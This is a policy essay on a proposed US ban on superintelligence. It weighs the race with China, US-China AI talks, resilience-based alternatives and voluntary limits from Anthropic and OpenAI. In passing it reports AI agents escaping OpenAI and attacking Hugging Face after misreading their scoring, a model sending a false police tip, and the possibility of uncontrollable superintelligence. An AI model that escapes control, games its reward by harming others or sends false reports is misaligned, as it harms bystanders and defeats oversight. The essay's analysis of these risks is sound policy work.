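The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wants a "more measured approach" and has called on President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

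### The case for going first

Several employees of the companies concerned support the bill, even though it would halt their employers' main projects. They are too few to speak for their industry. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports statements from two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

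Casar has also replied to people who say the United States should not stop without an international agreement. He argues that companies should not set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk, since no other industry works that way. Countries do not usually wait for a treaty before regulating medicines or aircraft.

The comparison works well for dangers that stay within the country. If an American model helps someone attack an American hospital, a domestic rule reduces the harm whatever China does. It works less well for superintelligence, because a system built anywhere could threaten everyone, so a national ban has to extend to other countries. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use policies such as export controls to stop superintelligence being built anywhere. The new department would work with the State Department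 on those agreements.

The United States would start with some advantages. It has most of the world's AI computing power, and its companies design the chips that most other countries want. Once Americans were obeying a ban, their government could also ask other governments to accept the same one. Making that request now would look like an attempt to protect America's lead. Allies that depend on American chips and cloud services would have good reason to agree, and a coalition of that size could then offer China a treaty in which both sides gave something up.

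It is less clear that going first would persuade China. In a negotiation, a country usually gets more for a concession it has not yet made. If American law already banned superintelligence permanently, China could accept the benefit and promise nothing. Congress could keep some leverage by setting a date for the pause to end unless other countries had joined, much as Aguirre's plan warns other countries that the American pause may end. But an end date would weaken the ban, and a government that wanted the race to continue could wait for the pause to expire.

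### The race with China

The Trump administration treats AI as a race that the United States has to win. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Republican-controlled Congress was unlikely to pass the bill, and Trump could veto it in that Congress or the next.

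The reasoning behind this position is serious. If advanced AI can plan military operations, find flaws in enemy software and speed up weapons research, a country that stops developing it may become unable to defend itself. A Chinese company could overtake American companies while they waited for a new department to hire its staff. China's government could then set the terms for everyone else's use of the technology. Under the ban, Americans would lose the benefits of further development and still face any risks from AI built in China.

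How strong this is depends largely on whether anybody could control a superintelligence.

| What the countries do | If the builder can control it | If nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States stops and China builds it | China gains an enormous advantage | A catastrophe follows, but probably later |
| Both race to build it | Whoever finishes first gains the advantage | A catastrophe follows sooner |
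| Both stop | Neither gains the advantage, and everyone goes without the benefits | Neither country causes the catastrophe |

Stopping alone is very risky for the United States if a superintelligence would obey its builder. But if it would escape anyone's control, the winner of the race gains nothing, and the United States is better off not building one even if China continues. This is why Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI would welcome an American ban on superintelligence while opposing a purely American ban on data centres. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could be controlled. Sanders cites the companies' own admissions that they are losing control of their systems, which is some evidence that it could not.

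Besides superintelligence, the bill's pause and its list of forbidden traits would stop models that people can control well enough to use for defence, medicine or business. Giving up those models alone would put the US at a real disadvantage, whether or not superintelligence can be controlled. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban, and a long pause is riskier than a short one.

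Scher and colleagues estimate that China is about six months behind. If so, a three-month pause would leave American companies ahead, but a two-year pause could leave them far behind. Trump's claim of a large lead supports a short pause, since a country that is far ahead risks less by taking a few months to work on safety.

Catching up would not guarantee that China then moved ahead at the same speed. Its developers can learn from published American research and train their models on the answers of American ones, and a pause would deprive them of newer examples. They also have fewer chips. But the shortage is not severe enough to rely on. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. A tenth of those, running at half their peak speed, could match the compute used for Grok 4 in

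5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 58 days. A company would have to gather them in one place and take them away from paying customers, but a government that thought it was winning the race could arrange that.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Events in the autumn of 2026 made it harder to defend the claim that China would never accept limits. Xi made a state visit to Washington the same week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". After the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China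 agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Such a channel would be useful even if the two countries agreed on nothing else. Hugging Face at first did not know whose agents were attacking it. If agents escaped from an American laboratory into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking. A quick admission from the US government could prevent retaliation. But the Americans would have to know about the escape, and in July OpenAI did not at first know that its agents had escaped.

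Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

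Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the promise would not slow the development of AI. It concerns how armed forces use their AI systems, and a military could satisfy it with one officer who approves everything the system recommends. The leaders also did not announce inspections, a limit on training or a count of chips. The meetings are evidence that both governments worry about losing control and will discuss it, but not that either would give up an advantage. The difference between Bessent's account and the written record is a reason to put any future promise in writing.

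China has also shown it will restrict its own companies. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, although foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the ministry said the controls were partly to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

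These rules are compatible with either view of China. Lists of restricted models and a licensing system would make it easier for a government to carry out a treaty. But a government preparing for a long competition would write much the same rules. The draft limits what leaves China but not what Chinese companies build at home, just as American chip controls slow other countries down without slowing the United States. It also exempts technology that is already public, so the Chinese open-weight models that people have downloaded would stay in circulation.

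### Adapting to AI instead of stopping it

Another objection to the ban is that it misdirects effort. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how soon it affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. A hospital, for example, cannot reorganise its wards every time a company releases a new model.

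They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which worries Casar most, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check and on open-ended ones, such as running a ministry or judging what a customer wants. If the gap persists, a system could prove theorems and write software better than anybody and still be unable to take over a country.

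Kapoor and colleagues want governments to reform their institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience could mean repairing software faster, screening orders for the materials used to make viruses, or keeping hospitals running when their computers fail. These measures protect people from Chinese, stolen and open-weight models as well as American ones, and they don't depend on a treaty. Hugging Face gave a small example of resilience in July when it detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

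This approach would also preserve more of the benefits of AI. The bill's list of forbidden traits would be especially harmful to those benefits, because an AI that can automate AI research could probably also help with research into cancer or batteries. Banning it would delay some of the medical breakthroughs that Casar hopes for. Delaying a successful treatment by a year would harm people who are ill now, without their ever knowing it.

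Resilience works best against harm that comes in stages, because people can repair the damage and prepare for the next attack. It offers much less protection against a system that could outplan its opponents everywhere at once, which is what the bill's supporters fear. People who think such a system is very unlikely should prefer to spend the effort on resilience, but those who put the chance at 10 percent could want both, since a hospital can still back up its records under a training ban. The two approaches conflict mainly over the benefits that a ban would delay.

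Poor performance on open-ended tasks also matters less than it first appears, because a system can do a lot of damage without good judgement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had misunderstood what would earn them a good score. If AI systems keep getting better at hacking but their judgement doesn't improve, they could become highly capable while being badly mistaken about what they are supposed to do.

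### What the companies have offered

The chief executives of the leading companies have called for more regulation than the Trump administration wants and less than Sanders wants. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous AI. Officials could then veto individual releases while development continued. This resembles the final step of the approval process that Sanders and Casar propose, but without the pause that comes before it. Like any control on releases, the veto would not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

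On 30 November Amodei announced voluntary limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would release no new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse were better. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

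Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week delay before a large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay gains so little time because Anthropic's staff can continue smaller-scale research and have better methods ready when training starts, and because its competitors have not promised to wait.

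The better reason for the delay is the work Anthropic does during it. Six weeks is enough to fix some known security holes, and a developer that finds a serious problem before training can avoid building it into the model. The 14-day wait could also be more important than its length suggests. It applies to the use of AI to build better AI, so staff would have two weeks to notice something wrong with a model before it helped to create the next one. Two weeks may not be enough, since Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police.

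On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

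OpenAI's proposal is a more gradual version of the ban. Sanders and Casar would set one permanent limit, while OpenAI would set a series of limits that companies could pass with evidence. A series lets people learn something at each step before deciding on the next. But somebody has to judge the evidence, and a group of companies that all want to proceed is badly placed to refuse one of its members. The suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would at least be easier to test than whether a system could disempower humanity.

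The companies' proposals have the same problem as an American law, because an agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. A company that thought it was losing could also withdraw from the agreement the next day. A law would at least hold the American companies to the same limit while their government negotiated with Beijing.
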